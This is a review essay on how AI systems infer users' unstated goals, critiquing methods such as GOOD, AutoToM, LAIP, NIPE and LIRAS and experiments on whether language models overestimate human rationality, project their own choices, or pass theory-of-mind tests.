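1. The assistant asks a question and the user answers.
2. For each goal on the list, the system prompts a language model to role-play a person who wants that goal, and measures how probable the model finds the user's actual words.
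3. If the placeholder scores highest, the system prompts a model to propose new goals.
4. The system removes goals that a model judges unlikely or unsafe, along with any goal that has come last for too many rounds.
5. The system scores the goals again and acts on the top few. If the placeholder still leads, it does nothing.

Suppose the list contains "I want cocoa" and "I want noodles", and the user says "I'd like something sweet". The model assigns that sentence a higher probability when it plays someone who wants cocoa than when it plays someone who wants noodles, so cocoa ranks higher. If the user asks for something refreshing instead, neither goal fits well. A person with no stated goal would be more likely to say it, so the placeholder ranks highest and the system looks for new goals.

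Step 2 requires the probability of every word in the user's message, and commercial models generally do not provide these probabilities. Ma and colleagues therefore used Llama 3 8B, a small open model, for the scoring, and GPT-4o-mini for the conversation and for planning the actions.

The published pseudocode does not pass a prior to the scoring step, so in effect every listed goal starts with the same probability. This would help the teacher who wants the spelling mistakes kept. If that goal is on the list with one rival, a single message that favours it by 3 to 1 raises its probability to 75%. With an accurate prior of 1%, it took five such messages to pass 50%. But one ambiguous remark from any of the other 99 users could now leave their mistakes uncorrected.

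The bias against rare goals has moved to the proposal step, since a goal that the model never suggests has a probability of zero. Pruning can have the same effect, because a deleted goal can return only if the model proposes it again. GOOD also ignores some evidence that a human assistant would use. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* points out that GOOD updates its beliefs from dialogue alone. If the teacher typed the misspellings back in by hand, GOOD would not update its beliefs.

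### Whether the placeholder catches rare goals

The placeholder is GOOD's only protection against a missing goal, and it depends on how a language model behaves when told to play a person without being told what that person wants. The model has to base this default person on its own picture of people. Suppose the default person behaves like someone drawn at random from the users the model imagines. The placeholder's score for a message u is then an average:

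P(u|unspecified) = Σ P(g) P(u|g), where the sum runs over every goal the model imagines people having

The placeholder's score is an average over the goals the language model represents, so it cannot exceed the score of the best one. If all of those goals are already on the list, the placeholder can never beat the best goal listed. It can score highest only when the model represents a goal that the list lacks. The placeholder can therefore reveal goals missing from the list, but not those the model also lacks.

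Rare goals are hard to catch even when the picture is right. Suppose the list contains only "clean text", the model knows that 1% of users want their mistakes kept, and the teacher's message is three times as likely to come from one of them. The placeholder's score, relative to the score for clean text, is:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.02

The model's errors could easily erase a lead of 2%. If half of all users wanted their mistakes kept, the ratio would be 2. If the teacher wrote "keep every spelling mistake", and that message were 1,000 times as likely from someone with the rare goal, the ratio would be about 11. If the model misread the original message as 3 to 1 evidence for clean text, the ratio would be below 1 and the placeholder would lose. On this account, the placeholder should catch rare goals that people state outright and tend to miss those they only hint at. A real model may not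 behave like this average. If it were told to play someone with no particular goal, it might just make small talk.

Ma and colleagues tested the scoring step separately, on multiple-choice questions. They wrote four rephrasings of each of the five answers, which gave 20 "goals". Llama 3 8B ranked a rephrasing of the right answer first 94.4% of the time, and 93.2% of the time with the placeholder added. The much larger Llama 3 70B did worse, at 88.3% and 86.4%. The "message" that the model scored was the right answer itself, so the model only had to match a sentence to a paraphrase of it. The results suggest that the placeholder seldom outranks the right goal when that goal is on the list. They don't show that the placeholder ranks first when the right goal is missing, because the right answer was always listed.

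### What 13 human evaluations can show

The main experiment with the original GOOD was a grocery task with 10 written profiles of shoppers. Four shoppers wanted a chocolate cake, including one with a gluten allergy, and the rest needed things such as a diet for anaemia or supplies for a café. GPT-4o-mini played both the shopper and the assistant. Ma and colleagues ran each profile once and compared GOOD with two simpler systems. One acted directly on the conversation without keeping a list of goals. The other kept a list but prompted a model to pick the most likely goal without calculating probabilities.

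A language model graded each final basket 20 times on how well it suited the shopper's profile. The researchers collected 13 human evaluations through Prolific, an online platform for recruiting participants. The model's scores favoured GOOD over the system without goals, but the human evaluations showed no significant difference. Both the model's scores and the human evaluations favoured GOOD over the system that picked goals by prompting. In a second task, with a simulated household robot, five profiles and 19 human evaluations, neither the model's scores nor the human evaluations showed a significant advantage for GOOD over the system without goals.

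The model grader may have been biased towards a system that shares its assumptions, but a study of 10 shoppers is far too small to show it. In a simple sign test that compares the two systems on each shopper, one system would have to do better for at least nine of the ten to reach the usual threshold for significance. A system that truly served 70% of shoppers better would reach that threshold only about 15% of the time. The human result is therefore compatible with both no benefit and quite a large one.

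The model's grades are not much stronger evidence. Grading the same basket 20 times gives a precise estimate of the score that model tends to give, but it doesn't increase the number of shoppers in the sample. The model was also unreliable on empty baskets. It sometimes described items that weren't there, and the researchers had to set those scores to zero.

One safeguard in the experiment was that both the human raters and the model compared the basket with the shopper's profile, which the researchers had written before the conversation began. An assistant that missed the gluten allergy would lose marks whatever its own model had inferred. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the shopper's messages from that profile, so the shopper talked the way GPT-4o-mini portrays someone with a gluten allergy. The test therefore could not catch a wrong assumption about how real shoppers express such goals.

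### GOOD without the role-play

In a revised version, Ma and colleagues dropped the role-play. The system now shows a model the conversation and two candidate lists of goals, and the model picks the list that better represents what the person wants. The winner gets two points in its favour and the loser two points against. Ties count for or against both. The system turns these points into a confidence score:

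confidence = α / (α + β), where α is the points in favour plus 1 and β is the points against plus 1

The system acts on a list of goals once the confidence is at least 0.85 and the variance, which measures how unsettled the score still is, is at most 0.02. Winning three comparisons in a row is enough, since that makes α equal to 7 and β equal to 1, for a confidence of 0.875 and a variance of about 0.012. The three comparisons could all rest on a single sentence from the user, and running more of them lowers the variance even if the user says nothing more. The score measures how consistently the model prefers one goal to its rivals, not how much the person has revealed. The comparison also merges the prior and the likelihood, so a developer can't tell which of them caused a wrong guess.

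A test on 30 multiple-choice questions shows that this version is weak when the model has to write the candidate answers itself. When the right answer was among the candidates, the pairwise method found it every time, while prompting a model directly worked 56% to 63% of the time. When the model wrote the candidates, the pairwise method fell to 33.3%, about the same as the other methods, which scored between 27% and 37%. The percentages may not carry over from quiz questions to people's goals, but the results fit the earlier point that inference cannot recover a goal that is missing from the list.

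The revised system did better with human raters, who gave its grocery baskets 75% to 77%, against 65% for a baseline that worked from the full conversation, and its robot actions 62% to 63%, against 44%. Ma and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between human and model scores in the grocery task, and take the model's grades as a reasonable stand-in for human ones. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because it can be reproduced from three pairs of averages, one for each method, and with only three points even 0.99 is not statistically significant. In the robot task, the model scored one version of GOOD 28 points above the other, while the human raters scored them 2 points apart.

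The users were still simulated, although the new profiles were more unusual. One shopper chooses dinner by tarot reading, and another can't bear mushy or strongly scented food. But nearly every profile also includes the instruction to "behave like a normal human", so what counts as normal depends on the model.

### AutoToM and LAIP

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, give the language model even more to do. Their system answers questions about what characters in a story want or believe. The model proposes a few possibilities for each hidden part of a character's mind, such as a goal or a belief, and estimates all the probabilities that connect them. The system also chooses which parts to include. It starts with as few as possible and adds more, or looks further back in the story, as long as this raises a score:

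U = −H − α|M|

H is the entropy of the answer, which measures its uncertainty. |M| is the number of hidden parts, and α is a small penalty for each one. In one story, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses, which a monkey then damages without her knowledge. The system's simplest account gives a 50% probability that she thinks the roses are fresh. The score is −0.733, just below the threshold of −0.693, so the system adds her goal and her actions to the account. Someone who keeps arranging the roses in a bouquet presumably thinks they are fresh.

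This procedure rewards certainty, which comes entirely from the language model. If the model is wrong about how people behave, the system can assign high probability to a wrong answer and stop searching. The method still works well on questions with known answers, averaging 80.9% on five theory-of-mind benchmarks, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone, the model it runs on. When the researchers chose the hidden parts by hand, the average rose only to 82.7%.

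Zhang and colleagues report that the model sometimes proposes irrelevant possibilities and misjudges likelihoods when several possibilities are similar. When they removed the step that discards unlikely possibilities, accuracy barely changed and the system processed 53% more text. This is weak evidence that pruning is harmless, because such benchmarks are mostly built from procedurally generated stories, which are unlikely to include many people whose goals a language model would assign low probability.

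LAIP, the system by Gelpí and colleagues, also uses a language model to generate hypotheses and likelihoods, but combines them with ordinary code. In one experiment, a diner walks towards a Japanese restaurant, finds it closed, turns round and eats at a Chinese one. GPT-4o had written 20 hypotheses about the diner's tastes, which all started with equal probability. LAIP assigned 48.4% to the correct hypothesis, that the diner likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican, while GPT-4o assigned it 1.2% when it had to answer directly. LAIP avoids the mistake in the earlier peanut example because it estimates what a person with each set of tastes would do given what that person can see at each step.

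Across ten such routes, LAIP's estimates with GPT-4o correlated at 0.94 with those of an "optimal" model. That model is the researchers' own formula, in which the diner heads efficiently for the favourite restaurant and makes a random move 1% of the time. So GPT-4o's assumptions about diners agree with a standard formula, but they may not match how diners actually behave. Gelpí and colleagues argue that similar formulas have matched human judgments well in the past, but they collected no human answers for this task.

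On a benchmark in which someone searches an apartment for an object, LAIP answered 67.5% of the questions about goals correctly, compared with 74.0% for humans and 34.0% for GPT-4 alone. It did better than humans when the searcher had updated a belief (80.4% to 65.0%), but much worse when the searcher held a false one (46.6% to 76.7%). This weakness is worrying because the hard part of goal inference is separating what people want from what they are mistaken about.

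In the most open-ended test, another language model simulated a woman named Alice, who usually ate whatever was available and chose Thai food only once. LAIP put 37.1% of its probability on her true tastes, Thai and Indian food. A direct prompt put 4.7% on those tastes and 62.2% on plain or comfort food. Because a language model simulated Alice, the test has the same limitation as GOOD's simulated shoppers. Gelpí and colleagues warn that a language model may propose "biased or stereotypical hypotheses", which such a system could then entrench.

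### Leaving the inference to a planner

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, used a language model mainly to translate text into code. Their scenarios describe a game show in which a contestant heads for one of three trophies. GPT-3.5 turns each description into code for the map, the rules and the contestant's moves. A planner then finds the most efficient route to each trophy, and a noisy-rationality formula converts the effort each route takes into likelihoods. The prior is also a formula, which makes nearer trophies more probable.

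In one scenario, the gold trophy is two steps east of Alice, the silver three steps south and the bronze five steps south. Alice walks four steps south, past the silver, so NIPE infers that she wants the bronze, and most people agree. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both favoured the silver when prompted to answer directly. Over 18 scenarios, NIPE's answers correlated with human judgments at 0.93, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4 and 0.10 for GPT-3.5.

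Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, extended the idea to scenes that combine text and pictures. In their system, LIRAS, the language model also lists the goals, beliefs or costs to consider, and each starts with equal probability. LIRAS's inferences had correlations with human judgments of 0.74 to 0.87. When the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote the code but answered without the planner, the correlations fell to between −0.11 and 0.57. For OpenAI's o3 working alone, they ranged from 0.33 to 0.81, slightly beating LIRAS on three of the nine measures. These models are old, and newer ones may need the planner less.

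| System | Who lists the goals | Prior | Likelihood | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD, original | Language model | None in the pseudocode, so listed goals start level | Language model, by role-play | Model grader preferred it to a system without goals, 13 human evaluations showed no significant difference |
| GOOD, revised | Language model | Merged with the likelihood | Language model, by comparing pairs | 100% with the right answer listed, 33.3% when the model had to propose it |
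| AutoToM | Language model | Language model | Language model | 80.9% on five benchmarks, 63.4% for GPT-4o alone |
| LAIP | Language model | Level in the main tests | Language model | 67.5% on goal questions, 74.0% for humans |
| NIPE | The scenario, which a language model translates | Formula that favours nearer goals | Planner and formula | Correlation of 0.93 with human judgments |
| LIRAS | Language model, from the scenario | Level | Planner and formula | Correlations of 0.74 to 0.87 with human judgments |

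The planner removes one route by which a language model's assumptions about people can distort the result. A critic can read and change the formula, as with the experts' estimates in Microsoft's Lumière, and can compare the translated code with the original description. The automatic checks in both systems mostly catch code that is invalid or won't run, so they can miss a wrong rule that runs. The formula also assumes that people act fairly efficiently, so it will give wrong results for someone who plans badly, though in a way that researchers can study.

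This design does not extend easily to conversation. A planner must be given the effort each action takes and the result it achieves. These are simple to specify for steps towards a trophy, but nobody has written a program that calculates how well "it should stay the way it was" serves a teacher's goal. Ying and colleagues suggest that future versions of NIPE might use language models to supply the likelihood of what people say, which would bring back the problem that the planner avoids.

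The high correlations also show only how closely a system's answers match those of human observers. The LIRAS paper uses this measure because, it says, its questions have no true answer. The NIPE study excluded 6 of its 46 participants for disagreeing with the majority on at least five of seven scenarios. This is a sensible way to remove people who weren't paying attention, but it also makes the human answers used for comparison more typical. A system that scores well will guess what most observers would guess, so if Alice wanted the silver trophy but wandered past it, both the observers and the planner would be wrong.

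### What companies tell their assistants to imagine

Commercial assistants do not usually keep an explicit list of goals with probabilities, but their developers' rules call for similar guesses, such as those about the 1,000 imagined users in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. OpenAI's comparable document, the Model Spec, sets out how its models should behave. When OpenAI announced an earlier version, it described the aim as "working to understand the user's goals, clarify assumptions and uncertain details", so that people can make their own decisions.

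When Claude imagines 1,000 possible senders of a message, the senders it chooses to imagine supply both the hypothesis set and the prior. Its sense of whether each of them would write that message supplies the likelihood.

Imagining many users who might have pasted a misspelled text is better than making a single best guess about what the user wants. If 1% of these users want their mistakes kept, 1,000 imagined users should include about ten of them, and Claude can choose a reply that also works for those ten, such as correcting the text and saying so. But if the model doesn't expect any of these users to be teachers who want the mistakes kept, imagining more users would not add them.

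Anthropic relies on the model's judgment because designers cannot foresee every situation, and the case for GOOD is similar. Fortune (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that models need to "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules". Anthropic also thinks models will behave better if they understand the reasons for what it asks of them.

OpenAI gives a different reason for deferring to users. It says that training models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It has also committed itself to optimising answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. Neither commitment specifies what a particular user wants, so its models still have to work out what the teacher is asking for.

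The companies have a point about fixed rules. A rule such as "never correct spelling unless asked" would suit the teacher but annoy nearly everyone else. It also assumes something about people, as the planner's formula does. But users can learn a fixed rule and work around it, which is much harder with a guess that depends on the model's unstated assumptions about them.

Real users can also object, edit the result or leave, which gives a deployed assistant evidence that GOOD's simulated shoppers could not provide. Both companies also want their models to clear up uncertainty, and the obvious way is to ask the user. But the assistant relies on the same picture of people to judge whether it is uncertain, so one that is 99.9% sure the teacher wants clean text has little reason to ask.

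## Experiments comparing models' assumptions with human choices

One way to check a model's confident guesses about what people want is to have it predict choices that people have already made, because the record of those choices does not depend on the model. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) did this with gambles and found that the models expected people to be far more rational than they were. People seem to make a similar mistake about each other, so a human judge may not notice the model's mistake.

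### Predicting which gamble people choose

For someone who wants as much money as possible in the long run, the rational choice is the gamble with the highest expected value. A gamble's expected value is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so a 50% chance of $10 has an expected value of $5. People often choose gambles with lower expected values. Many prefer a smaller sum for certain to a larger one they might not get, but will take a risk to avoid a certain loss.

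The human choices came from choices13k, a collection of 13,006 problems that each offer two gambles. At least 15 people answered each problem, five times each. Liu and colleagues used 9,831 of the problems, leaving out those that hid the probabilities or gave participants no feedback. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3 which gamble a person would choose.

When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with expected value and about 0.61 with real choices. Real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with expected value. The published error figures imply that most participants picked the gamble with the higher expected value in about 74% of the problems, whereas GPT-4o predicted that choice in about 97%. (The 0.61 and the 0.48 are not directly comparable, because the first appears to use the share of people who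 chose each gamble and the second only the majority's choice.)

The models also underestimated how much people disagree. In a trial of 1,000 problems, models using step-by-step reasoning gave the same answer whenever a problem was repeated, so the researchers asked only once per problem, and each prediction had everyone choosing the same gamble. The published figures imply that always guessing an even split would have given a mean squared error of about 0.05, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o. Asking GPT-4o for the percentage of people who would choose each gamble reduced its error only to 0.13. In the noisy-rationality formula, the models' predictions correspond to a β that is too high.

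Skipping the reasoning removed most of the bias towards expected value but did not make the predictions accurate. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and expected value fell to 0.28, but their correlation with people's real choices also fell, to 0.48. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to the answers GPT-4 Turbo gave without reasoning. The best fit was a mixture in which the model usually predicted roughly rational choices but sometimes made predictions that did not depend on the probabilities.

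A follow-up test varied who was choosing. GPT-4o made predictions for men and women of different ages, and then for a monkey.

| Who chooses, and how GPT-4o answers | Correlation with expected value | Correlation with real human choices |
|---|---|---|
| A person of stated age and sex, at once | 0.29 to 0.35 | 0.50 to 0.53 |
| A person of stated age and sex, step by step | 0.96 to 0.97 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
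| A monkey, at once | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| A monkey, step by step | 0.87 | 0.63 |

With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o predicted human choices more accurately when it was told the chooser was a monkey. So it could model a less rational chooser, but it did not do so when told the chooser was a person. The choices it predicted for a monkey were still more rational than those the human participants made.

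The wording of the prompt may have exaggerated the effect, because it described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which encourages calculation. But the models predicted the behaviour wrongly even though they were given the goal, and goal inference depends on the same kind of estimate, of how likely a person with a given goal is to make each choice.

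The payment rule is a more serious complication. Participants received 10% of their winnings as a bonus, and a loss counted as zero. For example, in a choice between a sure $5 and an even chance of winning or losing $20, the sure $5 has the higher expected value, but it pays a bonus of 50 cents, while the gamble pays an average bonus of $1. A participant who wanted the largest average bonus should have gambled. Some choices that look irrational by expected value may therefore have been sensible. The prompts also explained this rule to the models, so ignorance of it does not explain their prediction errors.

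### Inferring what people like from what they choose

The second experiment tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. It used a task from *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017). Someone chooses between bags of sweets, and an observer judges how strongly the choice suggests that the person likes, say, the black ones. The evidence is strong if the person picks a single black sweet over a bag of four other colours, and there is none if only one bag was on offer. In the 2017 study, people ranked 47 such choices by the strength of the evidence.

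Liu and colleagues gave the models all 1,081 pairs of these choices and built a ranking from the winners. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking. Both were close to the ranking from a formula that assumes noisy rationality and applies Bayes' rule, with correlations of 0.95 for GPT-4o and 0.98 for people. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's correlation with the human ranking was only 0.65.

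The researchers repeated the task with electric shocks in place of sweets, which made it harder. Human rankings departed further from the formula, and GPT-4o's rankings partly shifted the same way. The model's interpretations of choices were closer to people's (a correlation of 0.87) than to those of the rational formulas (at most 0.74).

As with NIPE and LIRAS, the 0.97 measures agreement with human observers. Nobody checked either ranking against what the chooser really liked.

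Suppose someone picks the gamble with the lower expected value, and an observer considers two equally likely goals. The person may want the most money, or may want something else, such as excitement, that makes either gamble equally attractive. If people who want money pick the better gamble 97% of the time, this choice is about 17 to 1 evidence against wanting money, lowering the probability of that goal from 50% to 6%. If they pick it only 74% of the time, the evidence is about 2 to 1 and the probability drops to 34%. An observer who expects too much rationality therefore treats an ordinary slip as a sign of an unusual goal, and a second observer with the same expectation would agree.

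Approval from a human third party is therefore a weak check on a model's interpretation. GOOD's human raters at least had each shopper's written profile, but a rater who sees only a conversation has to infer the goal and may make the same assumptions as the model. The person who had the goal is a much better judge. For example, the teacher knows whether the spelling mistakes were supposed to stay.

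The two experiments do not quite prove that people and models make the same mistake, because they use different materials, and rationality may be a good assumption about sweets but a bad one about gambles. Asking people to predict choices on the choices13k gambles would have allowed a direct comparison with the models, but Liu and colleagues did not do this. They cite Faro and Rottenstreich, who found that people expect others to be closer to neutral about risk than they are themselves. People therefore appear to err in the same direction as the models, but nobody has measured the size of their error on the same gambles.

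Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why models might overrate people. Writers and editors remove mistakes from much of the text that models learn from, and human raters may reward answers that match their expectations of people. Liu and colleagues propose separate training targets for matching human expectations and matching human behaviour. An assistant that infers goals needs to match behaviour, even when its users would find answers that match their expectations more convincing.

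### The false consensus effect

A model might also wrongly assume that people would choose what it would choose. Ross, Greene and House (1977) described this tendency in humans and named it the false consensus effect. In one of their stories, a professor lets a class vote on whether to write term papers alone or in groups of three. Participants who preferred to work alone estimated that 67.4% of people would choose to do so, while those who preferred groups estimated 45.9%.

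In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) gave the same four stories to four language models and told them to answer as 40 different college students. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the estimates that went with each choice.

| Story | People in 1977 | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 70B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a term paper alone or in a group | 21.5 | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 |
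| Sign or refuse to sign, at a supermarket | 18.3 | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 |
| Pay or contest a traffic ticket | 20.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| Vote for or against space research | 17.2 | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 |

Each model showed a statistically significant gap in three of the four stories. The gap averaged 10.6 points across all models and stories, about half the human average of 19.3. The results varied so much between stories that the average is of little use for predicting how a model would behave in another situation.

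Choi and colleagues made these choices for the models. They assigned each option in turn and wrote the prompt as if the model had already chosen it, because the models' free choices were too one-sided to compare. GPT-4, for example, chose to work alone in the role of each of the 40 students. The researchers report that the effect also appeared in the cases where free choices were split.

Assigning the choices ensures that the two groups differ only in the option they were given. But a prompt that states a choice may pull the estimate towards that option, as any other detail in a prompt might. This effect would not show that a model's own preferences shape its assumptions about people, which would matter more for goal inference. For example, an experiment with assigned choices cannot determine whether a model that would always correct spelling assumes that everyone wants spelling corrected.

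A gap can be reasonable. Someone who has no idea what others will choose can treat their own choice as a sample of one. The standard rule for estimating a proportion from so little data then puts support for an option at 67% if they chose it and 33% if they rejected it. That 33-point gap is larger than the gaps measured in people. This reasoning works for a person, who belongs to the population being estimated, but it works badly for a language model, because the model's choice is not a sample of what people choose and the model has been trained on a great deal of better evidence.

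Asking GPT-4 to reason before estimating had mixed effects. It cut the model's gap from 20 points to 0.3 on the space research story but made almost no difference on the supermarket story. There, asking the model to reconsider its reasoning as well raised the gap from 8.3 points to 24.5.

Something similar may happen when models do have their own answers. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025), models judged whether they agreed with a statement and whether most people would. The two answers matched about 90% of the time. That could be projection, but sensible people agree with most commonsense statements, so a well-informed model would often give matching answers without projecting.

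Simulated people can also agree with each other too readily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle and replaced each member with a model that started from that person's initial answer. After adjustments to make the scoring comparable, the simulated groups' rate of full agreement was higher than the human groups' by about 34 percentage points in chat mode and 44 in reasoning mode. This error differs from false consensus, since no model had to estimate how many people shared its view. It could still affect someone with an atypical goal in a similar way, because a minority that keeps disagreeing in a real group may disappear from the simulation.

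### Newer models and their own choices

All the models that Liu and Choi tested are now old. Many later experiments ask models to choose between gambles, but usually for themselves. Those choices don't show what a model would predict people to choose, because a model that chooses rationally could still predict that people won't, or the reverse. *BehaviorBench* (2026) therefore treats predicting a person's behaviour and making one's own strategic decisions as separate tasks.

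GPT-4o barely distinguished between its own choices and other people's. In another part of the gambling experiment, Liu and colleagues asked it which gamble "you" would choose. With step-by-step reasoning, its answers had a correlation of 0.93 with expected value, almost the same as the 0.94 when it predicted someone else's choice. If newer models still project their own choices onto people, becoming more rational would make their predictions worse.

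Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that rationality did not rise in every case. They gave twelve models 16 questions from psychology, six about preferences and ten about beliefs. In one preference question, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In a second version, the person receives $2,000 and chooses between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both versions offer the same choice between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the certain option in the first and gamble in the second.

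Larger and more advanced models gave the typical human answer more often on questions about preferences, and the rational answer more often on questions about beliefs, such as estimating a probability. Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers mostly matched people's on five of the six preference questions and were mostly rational on all ten belief questions. Telling a model to think like a rational investor made its answers modestly more rational.

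The paper is recent, but its models date from 2023 and 2024, before companies widely trained models to reason at length. That training seems to matter a great deal. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people on a small set of gambles. The choices of leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximises its expected payoff. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and 0.14 for people. The human figure is unusually low, probably because the researchers picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was the main cause of the difference between reasoning and conversational models.

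Conversational models were also poor stand-ins for people. The closest match among the leading models was Claude Haiku 4.5, with a correlation of only 0.42. Ge and colleagues also found that conversational models were much more affected than people by the order of the options and by whether they were framed as gains or losses. So a model can be irrational in ways that don't make it more like people.

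Two other papers fit the trend towards expected value. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), turning on a model's reasoning made its choices follow expected value more closely. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took a gamble 99% of the time when it had the higher expected value and 3% of the time when it had the lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed expected value less closely, at 84% and 11%.

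*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) suggests that most older models had calculated the expected value correctly when they chose against it, but gave more weight to the details of the scenario. Newer models act on the calculation and ignore details that don't affect it. This is useful when a model manages its own bets, but a model that also ignored such details when interpreting a person would miss some of the things people respond to.

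None of these results show how rational newer models predict people to be. A fair update of Liu and colleagues' work would test current models on the same gambles by having them predict what people chose.

### How strategic models expect people to be

A guessing game comes closer to measuring what newer models assume about people. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If everyone guessed at random, the average would be about 50 and the best guess about 33. But if everyone worked that out and guessed 33, the best guess would be 22, and each further step of reasoning would lower it again. Perfectly rational players who all expected each other to be perfectly rational would pick 0. Real people rarely do, so a good player has to judge how many steps the others will take.

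Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, had five models play 16 versions of such games, each under the same conditions as an earlier experiment on people. The models mostly guessed lower than the people in those experiments. They concluded that models tend to see their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do.

A model can guess lower than the average person without overestimating people, because the winning guess is also below the average. If 18 students average 36.7, the winning guess is about 24. Dividing each model's guess by the fraction in the rules shows roughly what average it assumed for its opponents.

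| Opponents and target | Real average | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, half the average | 27.1 | 25.4 | 40.8 | 39.2 | 18.3 | 4.0 |
| Undergraduates, two thirds | 36.7 | 24.3 | 33.0 | 33.4 | 22.3 | 4.2 |
| First-year economics students, two thirds | 29.3 | 30.8 | 39.2 | 35.6 | 35.0 | 23.9 |
| Game theory conference audience, two thirds | 19.0 | 23.0 | 30.8 | 32.4 | 11.1 | 1.1 |

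A number below the real average suggests that the model expected its opponents to reason further than they did. Llama 4 Maverick overestimated its opponents' reasoning every time, often by a wide margin, while the two GPT models underestimated it in three of the four games. On this reading, the experiment does not support the general claim that models overestimate how strategic people are.

Even this conversion assumes that a model made its best guess given its beliefs. The prompt also told the model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents, so it may have been imitating a student instead of trying to beat one. A model can also fail to work out its best guess. In a two-player version of the game, two thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number, so 0 can never lose. Yet the models averaged between 19 and 26 against economics students. Those guesses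 reflect a failure to solve the game, so they are little evidence of what the models thought of economics students.

*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) separated the two more cleanly by changing only the opponents. Of 28 models, 21 guessed significantly lower against other AI models than against humans. Their median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against AI models. These 21 models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, evidently did not assume that people reason as AI models do. A guess of 20 is the best reply to an average of 30, which is close to the economics students' average and somewhat below that of the other undergraduates.

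Kim interprets the difference as a sign of self-awareness, but people also guess lower against language models. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), they guessed 23 on average against language models and 29 against other people. A simpler explanation is that a model may have learned from text both that AI is supposed to be logical and that people usually average about 30 in this game, which economists have studied for three decades. That knowledge would not help it predict what people do in situations nobody has written about, such as how a teacher who wants spelling mistakes kept would ask for that.

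## Theory-of-mind tests and goals that are unusual or unstated

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. Psychologists have long tested it in children, and researchers now give similar tests to language models. Models do well on questions about what someone believes. Many do worse when they have to use that belief to predict what the person will do, as goal inference requires. The tests also show little about how well models understand people like the teacher who wants the spelling mistakes kept, because nearly all the tests score a model against the answer most readers would give.

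### False beliefs and the dispute over them

The best-known tests involve a false belief. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 58 papers, found that most research on machines had focused on these tests. In one story, a bag is full of popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before, can't see inside it, and reads the label. The reader has to say what Sam believes is in the bag. The right answer is chocolate, and to reach it readers must set aside what they know about the bag and consider what Sam has seen.

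The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave stories like this to 11 language models. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025). *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new stories for the study so that models could not have memorised them.

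Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, responded to an early version of this work by changing small details of the test stories. GPT-3.5 had solved the original story, in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When the bag was transparent, the model still gave a 95% probability that Sam believed it held chocolate. The figure was 98% when Sam could not read, and 87% when Sam had packed the popcorn and written the label herself. Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a good average, just as a machine that gets its times tables right but fails on 213 × 261 hasn't learned to multiply. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, also cite Natalie Shapira and colleagues, who found failures when they tested models with adversarial questions.

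In the altered stories, as in the teacher's request, nearly everything fits the usual case, but one detail reverses the answer. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, traced many of the failures to a missing piece of common sense, such as the fact that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise its contents.

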